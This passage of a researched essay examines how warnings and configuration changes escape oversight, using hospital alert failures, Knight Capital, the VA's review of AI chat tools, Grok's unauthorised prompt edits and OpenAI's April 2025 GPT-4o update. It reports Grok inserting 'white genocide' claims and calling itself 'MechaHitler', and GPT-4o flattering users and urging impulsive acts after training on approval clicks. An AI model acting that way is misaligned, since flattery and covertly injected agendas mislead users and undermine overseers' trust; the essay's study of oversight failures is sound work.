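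A deputy avoids the problem of two owners only if one person is responsible at a time. Suppose the owner handles 90% of warnings and the rest pass to a deputy, who knows nobody else will deal with them and handles 90% of those. Only 1% of warnings then go unhandled, compared with 16% in the earlier example. This assumes the deputy finds the leftover warnings no harder than the owner did. If the deputy handles only half of them, 5% of all warnings go unhandled, which is still fewer than the 10% with the owner alone.

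The VA's software already let clinicians name a colleague to receive their alerts while they were away, but this fails if someone leaves without naming anyone. Assigning the duty to a role can help. In the children's cancer service, a shared list of late results meant that follow-up no longer depended on the memory of whoever had ordered the test. The list covered only that unit, so a patient who moved elsewhere in the hospital could still drop off it.

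The deputy also needs a deadline to know when to take over. *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer*, a European trial published in 2021, gave clinicians 30 minutes to look at a patient's most urgent symptom alerts and eight hours for less urgent ones. They met the target for 85.1% of the urgent alerts and 95.0% of the others. The remaining 15% of urgent alerts were visibly late, so a hospital could pass them to someone else. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, a 2026 study at a large hospital, found that 5.43% of dangerous laboratory results had no recorded acknowledgement within 15 minutes and that staff took more than an hour to acknowledge 1.00%. The emergency department missed the 15-minute mark most often, at 9.53%, which suggests that it most needed a second person to call.

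These figures measure whether someone looked at a warning or acknowledged it. The Houston study gives a reason to measure more than that, since clinicians there neglected opened alerts almost as often as unopened ones. The software removed an alert as soon as someone opened it, or after two weeks if no one did. Singh and colleagues recommended that alerts stay on the screen until a clinician signs a statement of what was done, and that every hospital publish a policy on who must act. Neither they nor the later VA trial tested whether naming one owner reduces missed results, so the case for naming one rests on the association with double alerts and on the reasoning above.

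When the owner and the deputy both fail to act, the default determines what happens. The VA's old record system blocked doctors from signing an invalid order, so they had to correct it on the spot. The new system accepted the order and hid the mistake. For the sepsis tool, the hospital could agree that the alert threshold will revert from 75 to 60 if nobody has signed off the weekly check by Friday evening. The false alarms would then return, giving the nurses a good reason to ask who was supposed to do the check.

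Choosing a default is harder when every option carries some risk. Babcock & Wilcox could have told plants to follow Dunn's rule until Karrasch's department replied, but Hallman feared the rule might also cause damage. Someone with authority over both departments would have had to decide which risk to accept in the meantime.

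## How do changes to a system's settings escape review?

A sign-off applies to a system as it was when somebody reviewed it. If the configuration later changes, the approval can still look valid for years, because nothing written in it has become false. Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example had approved its tool after testing one version of the supplier's model with an alert threshold of 60. The supplier then releases a new version that scores the same patients about five points lower. The threshold is still the approved 60, but a patient who would have scored 63 now scores 58 and triggers no alert.

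At Boeing, creating a removal record cancelled the earlier quality approvals, so an inspector had to look at the part again. Software approvals often have no equivalent. Someone has to recognise that a change affects an approved system and tell the people who approved it. But many people can make such changes, and some don't know about the approval. The table gives typical cases for a hospital, with invented examples.

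| What changes | Who can usually change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier, sometimes without asking the customer | The new version gives the same patients lower scores |
| Instructions | Anyone at the supplier or the hospital with editing rights | A tool that drafts notes, told to be brief, starts leaving out allergies |
| Threshold | The hospital's digital team | Alerts start at 75 instead of 60 |
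| Data source | The laboratory or another IT team | A blood test gets a new code, and the score no longer includes it |
| Permissions | IT administrators | A tool that could only suggest tests can now order them |
| Use | Any ward manager or clinician | A children's ward starts using a tool that the hospital tested on adults |

Using a system for a new purpose doesn't change its configuration, so no log of settings will show it. A change of data source is also easy to miss, because the people who make it are usually working on something else.

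### A reminder that stopped for new patients

The best-documented example of a data change comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) analyzes four faults in the reminders that the hospital's record system showed to doctors.

One reminder concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid underactive. The software suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for 40.

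At first the fault had no visible effect. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but no reminder was due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to choose this reminder as an example while demonstrating the system, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

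The researchers estimated the loss by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system showed 23,519, so about 29% were missing. The number of patients affected was probably much smaller, because the same reminder can appear many times for one patient. The study did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

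### Three more faults at the same hospital

The team then graphed the counts for all 201 active alerts. They immediately noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires for children, had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011, while similar reminders for other ages continued as normal. The system failed to show an estimated 176,708 reminders over 850 days.

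Finding out why was much harder. Engineers who edited a rule had to record the change and the reason in a separate database, but the database had no entry for this rule after 2006. The record system also kept an automatic log of edits, though few people knew about it. The log showed changes at around the right times, but it had a fault, and the researchers could not work out the dates or order of the changes. They finally had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after it was changed. Someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which answers should count. No child could meet these conditions, so the reminder never appeared.

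Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, testing would not have helped, because staff at the time tested only the rule they intended to change. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. One came from a software upgrade that included some tidying of the code behind the reminders and that the hospital considered low-risk. Within days the system had shown about 859,000 more alerts than expected, including one recommending a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The other began when a separate service that classified drugs restarted and wrongly reported that no drug was an antiplatelet, the group that includes aspirin. For 19 days, doctors got reminders to prescribe antiplatelets to heart patients who were already taking them.

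Users reported both of these faults almost at once. A doctor can see that a mammogram for a baby is absurd, but has no reason to notice that a reminder for another patient did not appear. The two faults that stopped reminders from appearing therefore lasted for years, while the two that produced wrong reminders lasted for days or weeks.

Brigham had built its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. To find out, the researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. They most often blamed software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine had found any through continuing tests. None was totally confident of catching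 every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. But Wright, Ai and colleagues later found the same patterns across several organisations and record systems in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018).

Relying on users also works only if their reports reach someone who can act. At Brigham, users often knew about a malfunction when the software developers and the leaders responsible for patient safety did not, which suggests escalation gaps as well as technical ones.

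### What alert counts can reveal

Because users seldom notice missing alerts, hospitals have tried to find them by counting alerts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined 226 alert rules over five years at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, that used a widely sold record system. One researcher looked at a graph of each rule's history, and the team also tried control charts.

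A control chart plots a count over time, with a line at the average and limits on either side that ordinary variation should rarely cross. For counts of separate events, the standard deviation (how much the count typically varies) is roughly the square root of the average. An alert that appears 100 times a month on average has a standard deviation of about 10, so limits three standard deviations away are at 70 and 130, and a month outside them deserves a look. The researchers also flagged a rule if two of three consecutive counts were more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, if eight in a row were on the same side, or if six in a row rose or fell steadily.

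The researcher picked out 21 suspicious rules by eye. Four turned out to be malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations. The team could not classify the other nine, partly because staff had edited rules directly and each edit had overwritten the previous version. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study.

Three of the four began with an ordinary administrative task:

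- Pharmacy staff updated a list of medicines and replaced a dummy entry for an anticoagulant with the real one. The alert depended on the dummy entry, and it fell from at least 60 appearances a month to fewer than 10.
- A clinic's code was discontinued for scheduling and billing. An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, was tied to that code and stopped completely.
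- Analysts switched off a flu vaccination reminder after each winter and had to remember to switch it on again. In two winters nobody did, because the analyst who normally did it was on leave both times.

In the remaining case, someone edited a reminder for heart patients so that more medicines would suppress it. The edit should have made the reminder appear less often, but it appeared at least twice as often, and nobody could explain why.

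The control charts could be used on 154 of the rules; the others had no stable history for comparison. They flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious rules in this group, and 44 others. Kassakian and colleagues counted the 44 as false alarms but lacked the resources to investigate them, so some may have been real faults. If each rule is flagged only once, 62 flagged rules in five years is about one a month, which an analyst could manage. Based on four confirmed malfunctions, the researchers expected a hospital with more than 200 alerts to find one or two malfunctions a year.

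Counting has weaknesses that better software would not remove. A chart cannot detect an alert that was wrong from the start, because the error is part of the average. It also cannot detect an alert that starts appearing for the wrong patients as often as it used to appear for the right ones. Charts are also slow to detect that a rare alert has stopped, and some of the most serious warnings are probably rare. If an alert appears *c* times a month on average, its lower limit is *c* − 3√*c*, which is above zero only when *c* is more than 9. An alert that normally appears four times a month could therefore stop completely without crossing the limit, and only the test for eight counts in a row would flag it, after eight months.

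The count can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, the 2025 study from the Mayo Clinic in the US, used trend lines to track how often staff overrode about 1,500 alerts that interrupt their work. The trend line for one alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no errors in the alert's logic and no changes to it.

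Interviews suggested other reasons. Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Most of the extra overrides came from one site, where many nurses were new and felt that checking infection precautions was not their job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff. The alert stayed the same while the conditions in which it made sense changed, so a review of software changes would not have caught the problem.

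The Mayo study uses "malfunction" more broadly than the other two, to include alerts that work as designed but that staff nearly always override. Because it relied on override counts, it could not detect alerts that had stopped firing. The researchers found that the hospital followed up on new alerts for a few months, after which it was unclear who was responsible for them. They recommended that each alert have a long-term owner in the clinical service that uses it.

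### Knight Capital's eighth server

A change can also escape review when staff carry out only part of it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing new software on only seven of its eight trading servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

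The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the market. The program still contained Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the feature would no longer stop when an order was complete, which did no harm as long as nobody switched it on.

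In July 2012, Knight prepared code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and it reused the setting (a yes-or-no flag) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server, where the flag still activated Power Peg.

Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation and had no written procedure for installing code on this system, although other groups in the company had them. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

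From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to find the problem. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and no one in the group had the job of acting on them.

Knight's staff made things worse when, with the orders still going out, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Going back to an earlier configuration is safe only if everything that depends on the configuration goes back as well, though it is often a sensible default, as it would be for the sepsis threshold.

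The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the losses. This is plausible, because the fault was a difference between eight servers that should have been identical. But the second technician would have needed to look at the servers themselves. Someone who only confirmed that a colleague had signed for the installation could have missed the fault, much as the final inspector did at Boeing.

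In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate about the company's risk controls, but the reviews behind it had not considered how staff installed code or what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Even thorough reviews in March could not have covered the installation in July. Knight had also had a chance to learn from a smaller failure in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

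### Changes to Grok's instructions

Many AI chatbots follow a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Editing it takes minutes and can change the answers everyone gets. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X.

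In a statement quoted in full by the technology news site VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

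Of the three controls, only the additional checks would stop a change before it took effect. The other two could help people notice a change sooner, but users had noticed this one without them. xAI did not say who made the change or how it got past review, so it is hard to judge whether the checks addressed the real weakness. The statement does show that someone could edit the live prompt without approval, so the review was a rule that staff could break because no technical barrier enforced it.

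This was xAI's second such explanation in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI also attributed that to an unauthorised prompt change (The Decoder, 2025).

A different kind of change caused trouble less than eight weeks later, when Grok posted messages in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that the bot had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI later said, more specifically, that an update on 7 July to code "upstream" of the bot had restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours. As with Power Peg, a change elsewhere reactivated something obsolete that a company had left in place. xAI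 said that it had since deleted the old code.

The July incident also suggests a limit to publishing prompts. Readers can spot a change in the published text, but they may not be able to tell whether other code adds instructions to it. Brigham's database of rule changes had a similar weakness, because engineers updated it by hand, separately from the rules that were running.

These accounts all come from xAI, and nobody outside the company appears in them as having checked the cause.

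### When the provider makes the change

Grok on X is a public chatbot, so these incidents do not show what happens when a provider changes a model that an organisation has approved for a particular task. Customers usually select a provider's model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version. Others refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the model behind the name can change while the customer's settings stay the same. The provider decides when to release or withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and cannot test it on every task that customers have approved.

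Brigham's drug classification service is a close parallel from before such models existed. The hospital's reminder was correct and nobody had edited it, but it relied on answers from the service, and those answers changed. The fault was obvious to users but still took weeks to trace. If a language model became slightly more likely to leave a drug out of a summary, the change would be much harder to notice, because each summary would still read well.

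Using a fixed version lets the customer decide when to change, but only while the provider keeps that version available. It also delays improvements, including safety fixes. The customer's own data, instructions and patients can still change.

### Checking that the system still does what was approved

The faults at Brigham and Portland suggest that reviewing proposed changes is not enough. Pharmacy staff who update a list of medicines have no reason to submit the change to the people responsible for alerts, because they do not know that an alert depends on the list. A periodic check avoids this problem by testing the system's behaviour, whatever caused it to change. The organisation keeps a set of cases from the original approval and their correct results, and reruns the cases at regular intervals and after any major update. Software engineers call this *regression testing*. Wright and colleagues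 recommended it for existing rules as well as new ones, ideally by someone other than the person who built the rule.

The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault was in effect an accidental check of this kind. It would have missed the fault if the test patient had been created before November 2009, because that patient would have had the old drug code and still triggered the reminder. Test cases therefore have to enter the system the way real patients do now.

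Language models need more test cases because their answers can vary from one run to the next. If a model answered 95 of 100 cases correctly at approval and 91 a year later, the difference could easily be due to chance. A fall from 950 to 910 out of 1,000 probably would not be due to chance. Even a large set covers only the situations its designers thought of. The flu reminder would have failed a check in December but passed one in July, when it was supposed to be off.

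The main objection to reviewing every change is that hospitals and companies make small changes constantly, and the reviews would stop useful fixes. Kassakian and colleagues, who had good reason to favour testing, considered it necessary after a direct edit to a rule but "likely not feasible" after every change elsewhere in the record system. Delay can also harm patients. Brigham's staff corrected the amiodarone rule in a day, and a committee that met monthly could have left it broken for several more weeks.

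Reviewing large changes closely and letting small ones through is risky because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Brigham thought its upgrade was low-risk, and the lead reminder stopped because of two stray conditions. It may be better to base the level of review on whether staff can test and reverse a change quickly. A new threshold can go live the same day if someone records it, runs the test cases and knows how to restore the old value. A new model version, or permission for a tool to order tests by itself, should get a fuller review first. Medical device rules offer a similar compromise by letting the regulator approve certain kinds of change in advance.

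None of these studies tested whether periodic checks reduce harm to patients. The argument for the checks is that silent faults lasted a long time without them, and that a check could have found some of those faults with little effort. Entering one test record with the new drug code, a start date more than a year earlier and no thyroid test would have revealed the coding error in November 2009.

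## What did inspectors find about AI chat tools in US veterans' hospitals?

Rerunning test cases can show whether a system still works as approved, but only if someone has decided what the system is for. Clinicians in US veterans' hospitals have been using AI chat tools to write notes and summarise patients' charts without a settled list of permitted clinical uses. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose office also investigated the unknown queue, reviewed the practice in the winter of 2025–26.

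The VA Office of Inspector General warned of a "potential patient safety risk" in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum it published on 15 January while its review was still going on. It published the final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. Both identify a risk, but neither documents a case in which the tools harmed a patient.

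The inspectors began on 14 October 2025 and finished their analysis on 5 February 2026, with a break from 20 October to 12 November because of a government shutdown. They read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the VA's technology office and in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the department that runs its hospitals. They also examined instructions that staff had shared with each other and searched the VHA's safety reports. They don't report comparing AI-written notes with what happened to patients, so the review is good evidence of how the VA organised its oversight, but not of how often the tools make mistakes.

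### Two tools and two small offices

The two tools are VA GPT, which the VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in patient information with an instruction, called a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record.

The VHA authorised both tools for use with patients' health information, but neither document names a person or committee that approved them for clinical work. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing a month before the review began, Charles Worthington, then the VA's chief AI officer, described the security and privacy approval that every AI system needs before it handles veterans' data (*Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This approval can establish that a patient's data will stay inside the VA, but not that a summary of the data will be accurate. The VHA had guidance on using VA GPT in clinical settings, but the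 version the inspectors cite was still a draft.

Two offices promoted the tools: the VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and Worthington's team in the technology office. The inspectors described an informal collaboration between the heads of the two offices. Together they ran training sessions, wrote tip sheets and hosted online forums where staff discussed AI. They also gave advice on writing prompts, which staff were not required to follow.

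The two AI offices introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, one of two bodies that oversee patient safety programmes under VHA policy. The center's AI lead told inspectors about a single meeting with the VHA's digital health office and attempts to make contact that did not lead to a joint working group. In 2025 the center also asked for AI to be listed as a possible cause on the form staff use to report safety problems. The VHA shares that reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care, and there had been no formal decision on the request when inspectors asked about it.

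The center's difficulty resembles Bert Dunn's at Babcock & Wilcox. The center's staff were responsible for safety and saw a reason to be involved, but they could not change the reporting form themselves or make the AI offices work with them. The January memorandum had more effect, although it contained no recommendations. After it appeared, the VA's AI leaders gave the center a seat on the VHA committee that assesses AI, and the center and the Defense Health Agency planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

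### What staff used the tools for

The VA has no way to measure how much its staff use the chat tools for clinical work. The inspectors' best evidence came from an application that two VHA employees had made for sharing prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts (59%) as clinical. Of those, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

These figures show that staff used the tools for clinical documentation and wanted to help colleagues do the same, but not that 59% of all use was clinical. People chose which prompts to upload, and they are more likely to share a useful template for a clinic note than a request for help with an email. The count also gives equal weight to a prompt that one person tried once and a prompt that hundreds of people use every day.

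The size of the online forums is also hard to interpret. The larger one, for discussion of VA GPT, had 10,997 active users over 90 days but only 1,303 posts and replies. Many users were probably only reading, and some may not have been involved in patient care.

The inspectors had no error rates for the VA's own tools either. They relied on the rates that Asgari and colleagues had found in notes written by a different AI system, so the VA's rates could be higher or lower. Error rates would also vary with the prompt, and the VA did not centrally check the prompts that staff shared.

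Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors examined them, so their medical knowledge was not current. Before the final report appeared, web search was turned on in Copilot Chat, according to the VHA. This configuration change may make some answers more up to date, but the VA had no central set of tested clinical prompts to rerun after it.

### Notes that nobody can trace

The inspectors found that the VA had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. An AI-generated paragraph pasted into a chart looks the same as one a clinician typed.

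Suppose a pharmacist notices that a popular prompt for summarising charts tends to leave out medicines that a doctor has recently stopped. The hospital can correct the prompt that afternoon, but it also needs to find the patients whose summaries were wrong, because another doctor may have restarted one of those medicines without knowing why it was stopped. The hospital has no list of the summaries, and staff may have copied the prompt and edited their own versions. It could have staff read every note from the past few months or ask clinicians to remember when they used the tool, but neither is likely to find every affected patient.

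When the VA discovered the unknown queue, the lost orders were still in it, so clinicians could review the patients concerned. A fault in AI-written notes is harder to deal with because it can't be traced to the people it affected, even when everyone understands the fault.

A label saying only that a clinician had used AI would narrow the search, but it wouldn't show which notes came from the faulty prompt. Investigators would also want the tool, its version, the prompt and the date. Software connected to the patient's record could add these details automatically. Clinicians might have to label text pasted from a chat window by hand, and the records of overridden alerts suggest that busy people often fill in such fields carelessly.

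At the congressional hearing, Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, compared this kind of tracing to a food nutrition label. He thought that before patients consent to care, they should be able to see which parts of it came from a model and which from a clinician's judgement. He was arguing for patients' rights, but the same information would let a hospital find the patients affected by a fault.

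Without it, the VA depends on staff to report problems. The reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, according to the patient safety center's AI lead. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the form had no category for AI, and the lead said a safety manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient without recognising that a chat tool had played a part. For example, if a patient received the wrong drug because of a faulty summary, the report might describe only a medication error. Staff also report only a small share of all errors.

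The inspectors did not have the information to tell whether clinicians had caught the mistakes that mattered, so the lack of reports is not evidence of hidden harm either.

### The separate note-taking pilot

The VA applied much stricter rules to another tool that does similar work. Ambient AI Scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts a note for the medical record. The department classed it as "high-impact", which makes certain safeguards compulsory.

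| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting notes from visits | General office work, though staff also draft clinical notes |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Before use | Testing and an impact assessment | No such steps required |
| During use | Monitoring for poor performance and harm | No formal process to track AI risks |
| Training | Training and assessment of users | General training, tip sheets and shared prompts |

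The scribe's safeguards also include human oversight, a way for people to seek a remedy or appeal, and feedback from users and the public. The final report lists these safeguards but gives no results from them, so the comparison shows what the VA required but not how well the safeguards worked.

The difference matters because a clinician could bypass the scribe's safeguards without meaning to. If she pastes a visit transcript into VA GPT and asks for a note, she gets much the same result from a tool the VA has not tested for that task.

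The scribe has also moved beyond a small pilot and is available to clinicians at more than 75 VA medical centres, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reports plans to expand it further.

### Search engine or high-impact AI?

The high-impact category comes from an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs federal agencies' management. An AI use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as human health and safety. The memorandum's examples include diagnosing patients, assessing their risks and treating them.

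VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry for a patient's record.

The inspectors are right about how the tools work, but that doesn't settle whether the tools are high-impact. The VA could argue that a draft is not the principal basis for a decision if a clinician reads and corrects it. The inspectors reasoned similarly about their own use of Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They checked its output against the originals and concluded that this use was not high-impact because they did not base decisions mainly on AI.

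Two things weaken that defence for clinical work. The VA already treats the scribe as high-impact, even though people are supposed to oversee its notes too. Checking is also hardest where the tools save the most time. A doctor who asks for a summary because she has no time to read a long chart can't tell what the summary omits without reading the chart, so the summary may well become the principal basis for what she does next.

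The VA classified many other AI uses as high-impact. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the hearing that 72% of the VHA's listed AI uses in 2024 were high-impact. Worthington told the same hearing that the owners of all listed uses had committed to meeting OMB's requirements. But OMB's minimum safeguards are compulsory only for high-impact uses, so the commitment did little to safeguard clinical use of the chat tools.

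OMB's memorandum also gave officials a reason to keep rules light, because it directed agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. When the White House (2025) announced the memorandum, a senior official blamed such bureaucracy for the slow adoption of AI. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Worthington had read the memorandum as calling for both speed and caution. In an April 2025 internal email that the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, has put online, he wrote that the VA should be aggressive in using AI but apply "common sense safeguards" in sensitive areas, including health care.

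There is a reasonable case for leaving much of the responsibility with users. The VA has more than 400,000 employees, who can use a chat tool in many ways, and no office could test every prompt. Delay could also deprive users of time savings, since Worthington said they reported saving more than two hours a week. But a clinician who corrects a mistake in her own note can't know that colleagues elsewhere are correcting the same one, so somebody has to collect those corrections to see a pattern. The VA could also start by testing the 56 shared prompts for clinical notes, which is a manageable number.

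If the VA had classed clinical use of the tools as high-impact and then found some safeguards impractical, it could have considered a waiver. The memorandum allows waivers for high-impact uses, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Even a poor decision to grant a waiver would have left a record of which safeguards the VA had set aside and why.

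### Who has to act by April 2027?

The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who heads the VHA:

- Define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should apply to the chat tools.
- Build monitoring of AI risks into existing safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

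John Bartrum, the under secretary at the time, replied on 19 May 2026. He agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and gave April 2027 as the target date for all three. The plan is to issue guidance on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use. It doesn't commit the VA to classing the tools as high-impact or set interim limits on clinical use. The VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open on 9 July.

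Bartrum had already left on 6 July, and the department said his deputy, Lee Payne, would take over, according to Military Times' *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (2026). Days later, John Figueroa was the acting head instead, according to FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*. Figueroa had also held the post temporarily from November 2025 to January 2026, while the inspectors were at work.

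The recommendations name an office rather than a person, so Figueroa became responsible for them when he took the job. He also inherited a written plan with a date. However, a VHA working group on AI in health care is responsible for most of the work. The National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team lead the group together. Those two offices also introduced the chat tools, but they now work through a formal group and must report to the under secretary. The patient safety center is leading the changes to the reporting system.

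The chief AI officer has changed too. Worthington announced his departure in March 2026, before the final report came out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026). By September, Kimberly McManus was acting chief AI officer. She co-wrote a 2023 VA paper that the inspectors cite on the need for "clear guidance and guardrails".

Her office may not finish that guidance before staff get more tools. On 2 September she said that the VA would introduce new general-use AI capabilities that would "fundamentally change how we work", according to MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden*. The patient safety center has already supplied material for the support documents for upcoming AI products, so staff should get at least some safety advice with them. If the new tools arrive before April 2027, clinicians may again start using them before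 the VA has decided which clinical uses to permit.

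## How have AI companies handled internal warnings and sign-offs?

The VA's patient safety staff worked outside the offices that introduced the chat tools, and struggled to get involved. A company that builds AI usually employs the people who test a system, watch how customers use it and approve its release, so warnings should reach decision-makers more easily. Three cases at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggest that having these people in one company isn't enough. In each case, staff noticed a problem before the public did.

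The warnings failed in different ways. A company can lose a concern, reject it, or have a *missing process*. In that last case, there is no settled rule for what should happen once someone notices a problem, so staff have to improvise. The evidence is thinner than in the aviation cases because it comes mostly from the companies themselves and from journalists.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Almost everything known about the decision to release the update comes from the company's fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*,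 published on 2 May.

OpenAI checked new versions of its model in four main ways. It ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users, could block a release. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

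OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet added that work to its release process.

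OpenAI then considered whether to hold the update back because of the testers' doubts alone. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The company did not name those who made it or explain how the testers had recorded their unease.

On this account, the people who approved the release knew about the testers' warning but rejected it because they gave more weight to other evidence. A failed safety test could stop a release, but the company had no equivalent rule for a model that behaved oddly towards ordinary users, which made the warning easier to reject.

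The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked. During this kind of training, a model writes answers and shifts towards the kinds that receive higher ratings. The April update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also counted those clicks, so the company had trained the model partly to please users and then treated their approval as evidence that it was ready. The testers' impressions were vague but didn't depend on those clicks.

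OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Approving each change separately could not have ruled this out.

Willison (2025), commenting on the review, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. Testers' unease is a useful warning only if it is more common before bad releases than before good ones, and OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. If they found something slightly off every time, managers had some reason to discount their concerns.

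By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not working as it should. Staff changed its system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults, a sensible precaution given that Knight Capital had made its own problem worse by reversing its installation in a hurry.

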